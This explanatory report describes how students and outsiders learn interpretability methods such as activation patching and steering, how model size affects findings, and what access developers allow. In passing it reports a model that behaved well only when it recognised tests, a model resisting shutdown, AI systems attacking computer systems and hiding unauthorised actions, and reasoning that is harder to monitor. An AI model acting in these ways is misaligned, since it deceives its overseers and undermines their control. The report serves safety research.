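# Training students and non-specialists to do interpretability research on frontier-scale AI models: barriers and outreach

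## What it takes to study the inside of a large language model

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the specific mechanisms that produce a given behaviour. Engineers design the training procedure, not the mechanisms, and the network adjusts itself to the data, so "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Much of the interest in interpretability comes from AI safety. Tests that look only at a model's answers can miss a model that behaves well only while being tested, and many researchers hope that examining its internals would catch it. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues leave open whether current methods are good enough for that.

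Universities, non-profit organisations and volunteers run courses, bootcamps, fellowships and shared computing services to bring students and non-specialists into interpretability research. The largest models are the hardest for them to study, because studying a model's internals requires a combination of resources that only a few well-funded laboratories have in full.

Observing the signals inside a large language model is easier than making sense of them. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of a network's signals within minutes. Bau says most of the field comes down to asking what information the signals hold and which of that information the network uses.

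### Weights, layers and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises these lists in a series of layers. GPT-2 small, an early model that beginners often study, has 12 layers, while Llama-3.1-405B has 126.

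The weights are the learned numbers that determine how each layer revises what it receives. They stay the same for every input, and anyone who has them can run, inspect and change the model. The activations are the numbers the model computes for each input. Researchers call the sequence of activations for one token, from layer to layer, the residual stream.

Two kinds of component revise the lists within a layer. Attention heads move information between tokens, but only from earlier ones to later ones. The multilayer perceptron processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It writes a sentence by adding one token at a time and running again after each.

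An intervention changes some activations during a run so the researcher can see what happens to the output. Activation patching, the intervention most courses teach first, copies activations from one run into another to find which ones carry a piece of information.

### One experiment, step by step

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, present a browser tool that lets people with no background in machine learning do this by dragging one cell of a grid onto another. Their running example uses Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and two short prompts:

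1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". It predicts "Paris". Save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of". It predicts "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again. At layer 20, overwrite the activation at "um", the last of the four pieces of "Colosseum", with the one saved at "Tower" from the same layer. Let the remaining layers finish.
4. Read the prediction. It is now "Paris".

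The prompt in the third run still mentions only the Colosseum. Changing one list of numbers, at one layer and one token, was enough to swap the landmark.

Checking only whether the model's top answer changes is a crude measurement, since a patch could push the model halfway towards "Paris" and still leave "Rome" on top. Researchers therefore usually measure the logit difference, which is the right answer's score minus a competing answer's. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the Python library TransformerLens, demonstrates this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In the second version of the sentence, Mary gives the bag, so the right continuation is "John".

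Over eight such prompts, the model favours the right name by 3.55 on average, giving it more than 30 times the probability of the other name. On the swapped prompts, scored against the original answers, the average is −3.55. Each patch is scored by how much of this 7.1 gap it closes, from 0 if nothing changes to 1 if it fully restores the original preference. A patch that brought the difference up to zero would score 0.5.

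The tutorial then repeats the patch at each of the 15 tokens in all 12 layers, which takes 180 patched runs on the batch of eight. In the early layers, only a patch at the second mention of a name has much effect, and it restores nearly everything. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final word, "to", where the model makes its prediction. A single patch could not show this movement of information. The same sweep on Llama-3.1-405B would take 1,890 runs of a far larger model.

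From their successful patch, Lincroft and colleagues conclude only that one activation carried the difference between these two prompts. The same information may also be present elsewhere, and another pair of landmarks may depend on another layer.

The direction of copying matters too, and this is central to the practical advice that *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives to people who already know the basics. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that combines the two. If a researcher starts from a run on random words and restores one part at a time, only the neuron brings "Prize" back, because the head alone still lacks "Peace". If the researcher starts from the working run and breaks one part at a time, every part turns out to matter. The first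 procedure finds sufficient parts and the second finds necessary ones, so a beginner who runs only the first would miss the head.

### The other methods beginners learn

Students rarely learn patching on its own. A research course at Northeastern University (2026) teaches the logit lens in the first week of methods, then steering, patching, probes and, in week 8, circuits.

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to the activations of a middle layer, so that a person can read them as a guess at the next token. At layer 20 above "Tower", the cell that supplied the patch, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. In the John and Mary task, the lens shows no preference for the right name until layer 7. However, the lens only reads activations, without changing them. A token that ranks high in one layer may vanish in the next, and the model may rely on information that never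 shows up as a word.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the text from the activations. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, a network has three neurons whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) over many texts about cats, so the probe treats activations that point in that direction as a sign of cats. Anthropic used a probe on its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and found them between 8 and 17 percent of the time. Probes can answer the first of Bau's questions but not the second, because an accurate probe does not prove that the model uses the information, as the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes.

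Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to a model's activations during a run to push its output in a particular direction. The notes for Northeastern University's *Week 0* describe an example by Todd and colleagues, who gave a model pairs of opposites such as "hot:cold" and extracted the pattern that formed in its attention heads. When they inserted that pattern into the unrelated prompt "The word 'fast' means", the model answered "slow".

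A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to split a model's activations into many separate features, few of them active at a time, in the hope that people can interpret each one. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers could do this for models with billions of weights. Enthusiasm has since cooled. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams who mapped the same model got different features, and a feature with a precise label such as "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring passage. Newcomers also face a practical obstacle, because someone has to train the autoencoder before anyone can use it.

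In circuit analysis, the most ambitious of the methods, researchers try to identify all the parts of a model that carry out a task and the order in which they act. For the John and Mary task, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research traced a circuit of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, which find the names, detect the repeated one and output the other. Researchers rely on patching to find and check such circuits.

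### What the experiment requires

Each step of the Colosseum experiment depends on something that a newcomer may not have.

The third run requires overwriting layer 20 while the model is working, which takes access to the weights. Anyone can type both prompts into a closed model, which outsiders can use only by sending inputs and receiving outputs, and read "Paris" and "Rome", but they can't do the third run. That run is possible with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Downloadable weights don't make a model fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Patching experiments don't need this account, but its absence makes it harder for a student to find out where the model learned about the Colosseum.

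The weights then have to fit in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run neural networks. The GPT-2 small tutorial runs in a browser, using a GPU that Google lends out, but the weights of the largest open model fill about 5.6 terabytes. Lincroft and colleagues avoided the problem by running Llama on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US service that hosts large open-weight models and runs researchers' experiments on them.

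Ordinary software for running models returns text and hides the intermediate calculations, so the experimenter also needs a library that can pause at a layer, read the numbers there and replace them. TransformerLens does this, but someone must first write support for each new model architecture, a limitation described in *MURANO* (2026), a paper on a newer toolkit. NNsight, the Python library for NDIF experiments, also works on a user's own machine. Users of either library need to know how PyTorch, the standard programming framework for neural networks, represents a model.

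This takes skill, and the Northeastern course requires linear algebra, probability, deep learning, Python and PyTorch. But programming may be the smaller part of that skill. Before they built their tool, Lincroft and colleagues gave thirteen philosophy graduate students a notebook tutorial on the logit lens. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in prompts of their own. One wrote "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw the middle layers rank "steward" highly before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student could not say what this showed about the model in general. Most of the group had the same trouble, and the researchers concluded that the barrier was designing experiments. They acknowledge that thirteen people from one discipline is a small sample, but the Colosseum example illustrates the difficulty. The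 two prompts must differ in only one respect, each must have a predictable one-token answer, and it helps if they match token for token. In Northeastern University's *Week 5* notes, "France" and "Germany" are an acceptable pair, but "France" and "The United States of America" are not, because their lengths differ.

Studying a model also requires a suitable research question. The Northeastern course first asks its students whether they can find a model that shows the phenomenon and whose internals they can examine. These two conditions can conflict. Almost any model can place the Colosseum in Rome, so a small one is enough to study that. But a legal scholar who wants to know how a model weighs precedent needs one that handles precedent competently, which suggests using one of the large models that are hardest to examine. People from outside computer science matter at this stage because they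 know which concepts in their field are worth looking for. For that reason, each team in the course includes a doctoral student from another discipline, along with a computer scientist and a member of Bau's laboratory.

Finally, a learner needs someone who can check the work. When a patch leaves the prediction unchanged, the information may be elsewhere, the prompts may be bad, or the software may have a bug, and a learner has no way to tell which. In an early trial of PatchLens, two users lost confidence in the tool after a stray space at the end of a prompt produced misleading output. Subtler problems mislead experienced researchers. Some models contain backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does a job, which makes the disabled head look unimportant. Mentors have tended to share advice on such problems before it is published. *How to use and interpret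 activation patching* went to the scholars of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, in July 2023, and the public version came out the following April.

### Outsiders and frontier-scale models

Here, an outsider is anyone who tries to do this research without the resources of a laboratory that trains large models. This includes students, academics without a large computing cluster, researchers in other fields, and people who live far from the cities where laboratories and mentors are concentrated. They lack different things. A computer science professor may have all the necessary skills but no hardware that can run a large model. A linguist may have an excellent research question but not know PyTorch. A capable student in a city with no interpretability group may find all the software online but have nobody to check the results.

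A frontier-scale model is one near the size and ability of the strongest models of its day. For open-weight models, a practical test is also that the model is too large for an ordinary research server. Among closed models in late 2026, the label fits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 overtook Carbon in November with a score of 65 on a widely used composite of ability tests.

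The clearest case among open-weight models is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 5 November 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed, far more than any consumer machine can handle, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. The French company Mistral released the weights of its 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

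All three qualify by size, but their ability is more arguable. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm behind the composite score, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 and the best closed model 58. It reported that the gap between open and closed models had widened from 3 points to 12, but the index had also moved to a new version, so the increase reflects changes in both the models and the tests. The gap is smaller in blind votes by users. In ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) for the third week of November, the top Chinese model, Kimi K3, ranked 22nd but was only 39 points behind the leader. On that kind of scale, a 39-point gap means voters would prefer the leader about 56 times in 100.

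Which models count as frontier-scale also changes over time. Llama-3.1-405B was frontier-scale when Meta released it in 2024, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly seven times as many weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro also has 40 times as many as the Llama model in the Colosseum experiment, and more than 20,000 times as many as GPT-2 small, the model in which researchers worked out the John and Mary circuit.

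## Paper counts and model comparisons: which models are studied, and whether size matters

A student who learns on GPT-2 small is using a model about the size of those used in much interpretability research. How much the student misses depends on whether findings from small models hold in large ones. Several teams have counted which models the field studies, and a few have run the same analysis on models of different sizes.

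### What the counts show

The most detailed count is in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the service Lincroft and colleagues used to run Llama. The team was making a case for its own service, so its method is worth examining closely.

They began with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review by Ferrando and colleagues. They dropped surveys, tutorials, library reports and model cards, anything from before 2019, and papers that experimented only on closed models, custom models or networks other than transformers (the architecture behind today's language models). That left 184 papers. For each one they noted the largest open-weight model it covered and looked up that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects with four options per question, so guessing earns about 25 percent.

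Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied only models that scored below 40 percent, although better open models existed. A small group studied models that scored 70 percent or more. The models in the papers were also smaller than the typical open model, and the gap grew. In 2019 and 2020, the median openly released language model had 2.7 times as many weights as the median model in the papers. By 2024 it had 10.3 times as many.

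Some of the team's choices understate the gap. Scoring each paper by its largest model overstates the model size for papers that did most of their work on a small one, and leaving out custom models removes the toy networks that researchers train for a single experiment. Other choices may exaggerate the gap. Reviews tend to cite the papers that introduced each method, and researchers usually introduce methods on small models. Work on the papers from spring 2023 also began before Meta released its first Llama models that February. The 184 papers come from one bibliography, so they reflect one team's view of what matters in the field.

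MMLU is an awkward measure for this purpose. A few models had no score on either of the two leaderboards the team consulted, so the team gave them the scores of models of similar size. Most of these were relatives of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. A low score also doesn't make a model unfit for study. GPT-2 small would do little better than guessing on a law exam, but it reliably picks "Mary" over "John", which was the behaviour researchers wanted to explain.

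Newer counts are narrower. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews studies of what language models know about syntax, with data up to July 2025. BERT supplied 30 percent of the results in its database, and BERT and its variants together supplied 58 percent. The reviewers attribute this to BERT's early availability, its strong results for its time and its suitability for many kinds of question, and they see a recent move towards a wider range of models. Work on syntax peaked in 2022, so older models would dominate any count of it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) covers the field more broadly and still lists small models and simplified tasks among the technical reasons why findings seldom change what people do.

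### Why researchers choose small models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reasoned that because capable open models were available, the gap "may also be due to engineering and infrastructural barriers". This is hard to dispute for the largest models. They estimate that a laboratory with 80-gigabyte GPUs can study models of up to about 70 billion weights. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of GPU memory spread over several machines, and the experimenter's code has to work across all of them.

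But the 60.6 percent figure is about the low end of the range, and researchers didn't need several machines to run a model that scores above 40 percent on MMLU. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scored about 60 percent and fits on one good consumer graphics card. Yi-34B, one of the more capable models in the survey, takes about 68 gigabytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. A researcher still using GPT-2 in 2024 could have switched to a much more capable model without a cluster. The difficulty of running giant models therefore can't be the main reason most of these papers studied models that score below 40 percent.

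Speed is a weak rival explanation at this scale. In the same team's tests, patching a batch of 32 prompts took 0.07 seconds on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and 0.34 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B. The difference matters only for methods that need many thousands of runs.

The need for known answers better explains why researchers study small models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests whether automatic methods for finding circuits recover the right ones. The team used a cluster of H100s, GPUs that could each hold more than a hundred copies of GPT-2 small, but still studied GPT-2 small, along with a four-layer model and some tiny transformers that other researchers had built around a known computation. The choice makes sense because a method for finding circuits can only be graded where someone already knows the circuit. Small models also let the team repeat its experiments with 30 random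 seeds.

This preference reinforces itself, because a newcomer who wants to compare a method with earlier results has to use the models on which those results exist. Mueller and colleagues (2025) chose four models for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, partly for their prominence in the field. The largest has 8 billion weights. They included GPT-2 small, although they warned that it may rely on "qualitatively different mechanisms" because it is so much weaker than the others.

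A small model is sometimes the better subject. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) studies how GPT-2 small learns artificial languages with rules that no human language follows, and compares the model to a laboratory mouse. The researchers wanted control over its training, which closed models don't allow. They also expected a much stronger model to learn an impossible language by memorising it, which would hide the difference they were looking for. They claimed that experiments on GPT-2 small transfer easily to most large models, but the model comparisons below only partly support this.

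Other researchers do name access as the obstacle. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) covers models from 25 million to 8 billion weights, and the researchers say they had no access to the internals of frontier-scale models. They argue that their findings should carry over because the results were consistent across the sizes they tested. Those sizes span a factor of 320, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is 350 times larger than the largest model they tested.

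Cost can deter even a model's owner from studying its internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) describes an investigation into why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The researchers put off examining the model's activations because doing so on a frontier model was expensive.

These findings suggest that engineering difficulties keep most researchers from studying models above roughly 70 billion weights. Below that size, reference answers, familiar tools and the needs of the research question seem to matter more in choosing a model. A service that hosts large models removes the engineering difficulties but does little about the other factors.

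### Do circuits carry over to larger models?

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) tracks the circuits for a few simple tasks, including the John and Mary task, through the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Individual heads sometimes changed function, even late in training, but the overall algorithm for the John and Mary task stayed the same. Larger models used more components for it. Tigges and colleagues concluded that circuits in small, fully trained models can inform research on larger ones. This is encouraging for students, though the largest model in the study has a thousandth of the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

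In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues studied a larger model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights. DeepMind never released it, so only insiders could have done this work. The study examined how the model, once it has identified the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, gets from the text of that answer to its letter.

The standard methods worked with little adaptation. The team measured how much each component added to the score of the right letter, looked at which tokens the attention heads read from, and patched activations. These methods identified a small set of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons that produce the answer. Some of the heads seemed to use a feature for position in a list, such as "the third item". When the team compressed the signals these heads use into far fewer dimensions, the heads still worked on ordinary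 questions.

Then they replaced the usual letter labels with random letters, and the explanation only partly held. The heads were evidently doing more than reading off a position in a list. The tools worked on a model with 70 billion weights, but the understanding they gave was incomplete. An outsider could try the same study today on an open model of that size, such as Llama-3.1-70B.

Researchers generally expect circuits to be harder to find in larger models, because a larger model can spread each job over more parts. Venkatesh (2026) tested this on six models with up to 7 billion weights in *Architecture, Not Scale*. The study is also an example of what one outsider can do. Venkatesh, at the Manipal Institute of Technology in Bengaluru, is the only author, and the GPU time came from the rental company RunPod.

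Three of the models are from the Pythia family and three are from Qwen2.5, and the two families have different attention heads. A head matches a "query" against the "keys" of earlier tokens to determine which ones to read, then copies "values" from those tokens. Each Pythia head has its own keys and values, while groups of six or seven Qwen2.5 heads share one set, which saves memory.

Venkatesh ablated (switched off) the heads, starting with the most important. The score is the number of heads switched off before the model lost 80 percent of its performance. One task used John and Mary sentences, another required the model to continue a repeated pattern in random sequences, and a third tested simple facts.

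| Model | Keys and values | Names | Repeated pattern | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | separate | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | separate | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | separate | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | shared | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | shared | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | shared | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The facts column uses only facts that all three models in a family know. Within each family, the numbers don't rise steadily with size. The difference between families is much larger, which Venkatesh attributes to shared keys and values. Since most large commercial models share them too, the paper suggests that these models may be easier to analyse than people assume.

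That conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. Switching off a shared set in Qwen2.5 affects six or seven heads at once, so the two families' scores are in different units. Qwen2.5-7B has 112 such sets, and Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 separate heads. On the repeated pattern, the Qwen model broke after losing about 5 percent of its sets, and the Pythia model after losing about 3 percent of its heads. When the losses are compared as percentages, only the result on facts still favours Qwen2.5.

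The facts column also has problems. Venkatesh had to switch off 135 of Pythia-160M's 144 heads, which hardly amounts to finding a circuit. For Pythia-6.9B, the number of heads removed was 93 on the facts that all three Pythia models recall, but only 4 on the longer list of facts that it recalls itself. A measure that varies this much with the choice of facts can't tell us much about the effect of size. The paper also gives two different figures for Qwen2.5-0.5B on facts, one removal in the table and eight in the text.

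Some of the models can barely do the name task. Pythia-160M favours the right name by a logit difference of 0.29, or odds of about 4 to 3. GPT-2 small scored 3.55, but on different sentences, taken from the TransformerLens tutorial. Mueller and colleagues hold that a mechanistic analysis means little unless the model performs the task well, and by that standard the results at the bottom of the table are weak evidence.

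Venkatesh acknowledges a basic difficulty: Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training recipes. Only matched models, trained with and without sharing, could isolate the effect of the heads. The study still gives some reason to doubt that circuits get steadily harder to break as models grow to 7 billion weights. This is compatible with the findings of Tigges and colleagues, who measured how many parts a circuit needs, while Venkatesh counted how many removals it takes to break one. A circuit can gain parts and still depend on a single bottleneck.

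### Where small models have misled

Early interpretability work led many researchers to believe that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate those concepts. In late 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that the field had misread the early evidence and that the mixing came from ordinary, mostly fixable problems in the early models researchers studied. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Goodfire estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function.

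Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* collects reactions to the work. Some people at OpenAI called it a historic moment, while interpretability specialists were more inclined to call it fine. Mowshowitz himself thinks it is solid and important, but he points out that the apparent jump from 1.7 to 90 percent of neurons being interpretable is not a like-for-like comparison.

If Cammarata is right, the small, old models that students practise on are harder to interpret than modern ones. Struggling to understand GPT-2's neurons would then tell students little about modern networks. Qwen3-32B takes about 64 gigabytes, so it still fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU.

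In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) finds Goodfire's evidence impressive. In one Goodfire test, for instance, removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the model's error by only 2.9 percent. But the writer notes that outsiders can't know whether the techniques work on AI labs' closed models, whose architectures are secret, and guesses that at least some would.

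Another problem is that small models don't show some of the worrying behaviours researchers want to study by themselves. Researchers often train such a behaviour into a model and call the result a model organism. They then know for certain what is wrong with the model, which they don't in real cases. Making a model organism also looks like an ideal project for a student with one GPU.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests how much results depend on how the model organism was made. It applies four techniques that look inside the model to 61 organisms, built from two base architectures with seven training methods and three families of quirk. It also includes another 96 models trained to imitate some of those 61. Even among organisms that showed their quirk equally often, some were far easier to interpret than others. The training method that produced the most readable organism for one quirk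 or architecture rarely did so for another. The paper recommends testing any interpretability method on several differently made organisms, which for a student means several times as much model training before the first result.

Size is hard to study in isolation because nobody designed the available models as an experiment. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that they exist because of particular research or commercial interests and aren't a representative sample of possible models. It recommends that individual researchers use families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers trained them under controlled conditions and published more than the final weights. No open family of this kind comes close to a trillion weights.

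### What the laboratories now want to study

In a December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped making the reverse-engineering of whole networks its main goal. It was disappointed by the progress, including its own, and existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, which tend to involve large models, long written reasoning and models that act over many steps. The team now picks a problem relevant to the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method first.

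Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0 percent, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it during the tests, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

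A student could do this kind of steering in the first weeks of a course. The obstacle was access, because the behaviour appeared in a closed model and was severe enough there to be worth studying. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly attribute the success of Lindsey's team partly to being among the first to look inside each new frontier model and to having private records of its training.

The post's list of settings where a researcher has a fair chance of finding something useful leaves out toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, and model organisms. The team writes that such models are so far from the frontier that a researcher can easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". They still think great projects on these models are possible, but ask for a stronger argument that the result will matter.

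The same post is more encouraging for outsiders. Simple methods need less hardware and engineering, which fits the advice of Neel Nanda, one of its authors, that newcomers need little computing power. The Gemini shutdown puzzle also required no access to the model's internals. The team read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused, because it had been told both to finish a set of maths problems and to let itself be shut down. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Anyone who can prompt a model and read its reasoning could do the same.

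One objection to the change was that demanding payoffs within about ten years steers people away from the curiosity that leads to major discoveries. The team partly addressed this in the post itself, which allows open-ended exploration but gives researchers a time limit, two weeks if possible, to show that an insight predicts something.

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team described a similar move in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks. It now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research on how models think at different levels of abstraction.

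One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how they think. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic wants tools for monitoring activations instead. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators then need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

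This makes the Gemini case look less reassuring for outsiders, because reading a closed model's reasoning is one of the few ways they can study it, and Lindsey expects this method to work less well as models improve. The laboratories' priorities also reflect what only laboratories can do, so students don't have to adopt them. But those priorities affect which skills laboratories are likely to look for, and a portfolio of only GPT-2 circuits now needs more explaining than it did in 2023.

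### Which questions suit a small model

A small model is enough for learning the methods, and it is often the best place to test a new method because researchers already know some of its circuits.

Small models may also be the only option for questions about training, since no university could run these experiments on a model with a trillion weights. *At the Edge of Understanding* trained GPT-2 from scratch on a single GPU, and the Pythia family includes snapshots from throughout training. At this scale, researchers can study when an ability first appears or what happens if the training data change.

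For behaviours that small and large models share, such as keeping track of names, a small model is a good source of hypotheses. The study by Tigges and colleagues gives some reason to expect the same algorithm in a larger model, though with more parts and probably in different heads, so the student has to look for them again. The Chinchilla study also suggests an easy check before making any claim, changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the answer labels, to see whether the explanation still holds.

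The legal scholar's question about precedent needs a more capable model, but not necessarily one with a trillion weights. Open models of 30 to 70 billion weights run on one or a few GPUs, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues single out Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B as capable models that other researchers had begun to study. These models are still less capable than the strongest open ones.

Test awareness is harder for outsiders to study. Google DeepMind's post mentions that researchers can produce it in open models by training them further on synthetic documents, which gives outsiders a version to work with. A detection method's failure on such a model is a useful warning, but its success is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the training method that produced the awareness, and *The Model Organism Lottery* shows how much that choice affects the result.

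Explaining why a particular closed model attacked a system or hid what it had done requires that model's activations, which only its developer has. Studying a small model cannot provide that explanation.

The largest open-weight models are available to study, but results from smaller models so far provide little evidence about them. Goodfire's claims about neurons do extend to models with trillions of weights, but the largest model in the circuit studies is Chinchilla. It has a fortieth as many weights as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the circuit explanation for it was only partial.

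## Access terms: what model developers let outsiders see

A student who moves from Llama to one of the strongest closed models can no longer use nearly every method taught in a beginner's course. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists text as the model's only output, so outsiders get no weights, activations or gradients (the numbers that show how a small change to each weight or activation would change the output).

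### What the interfaces return

Some closed models used to return a little more than text. An interface that gives the log probability of each candidate token lets an outsider measure the logit difference from the John and Mary experiment. A token's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary. That sum is the same for every token, so it cancels:

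log p(Mary) − log p(John) = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A student could reproduce the unpatched half of the experiment on a closed model if the interface returned log probabilities for both names.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must not request log probabilities while a model's reasoning is on, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. It can be turned off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so developers can avoid the restriction on those models. In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* on OpenAI's user forum, a developer described losing log probabilities when they moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini. Outsiders see less of the strongest models in this respect than they once did.

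Outsiders also mostly see a summary of a model's reasoning, not the full text that Google DeepMind's team read to solve the Gemini shutdown puzzle. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide to GPT-5.5, users pay for reasoning tokens but can't read them. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens. The user's organisation may have to verify itself before the user can see even the summaries, which is awkward for someone studying alone. From mid-2025, Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in the shutdown puzzle, also returned summaries.

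Depending on a setting, Anthropic returns either a summary of Claude's reasoning or no readable reasoning. It attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the user sends back unchanged on the next turn. For some accounts and models, Anthropic now rejects the request if anything before that encrypted block has changed. This prevents researchers from doing a text version of activation patching, in which they keep the reasoning from one conversation but change the prompt that led to it. The user can delete the block and continue, but this also removes the reasoning from the model's input.

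When OpenAI first hid its models' reasoning in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to keep rivals from training their own models on the text, and he called the policy a big step backwards. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models do expose their raw reasoning, which the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes as meant for analysis and safety research.

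### Proposals for something in between

Structured access is an alternative to letting outsiders download a model's weights or only read its answers. The developer keeps the model on its own machines and decides what each user may do with it. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an early statement of the idea from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than paying customers.

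*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) used a review of 66 AI safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers to study how much access outside researchers need. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models built by the researchers' own organisations, 9 studied open models and 2 mixed several kinds of access. None relied on an API alone. The sample began with the output of five companies and research organisations, so it probably overstates how much interpretability research is done on in-house models. But the interviews also suggested that interpretability needs deep access, and one researcher said "you'd need everything".

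Yet the research interface that Bucknall and Trager recommended leaves out activations and weights, because they considered these internals too sensitive and the methods that use them too immature. The interface would offer token probabilities, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), families of related models, stable versions and more information about how the developer trained each model. This would have helped people who test models' behaviour, but an interpretability student still could not have done the third run of the Colosseum experiment.

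*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access means full access to the system. The paper also describes an intermediate level, "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any computation on the model but can't copy its weights.

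| Operation | Black-box access | Bucknall and Trager's research interface | De facto white-box access | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts, read answers | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read token probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes |
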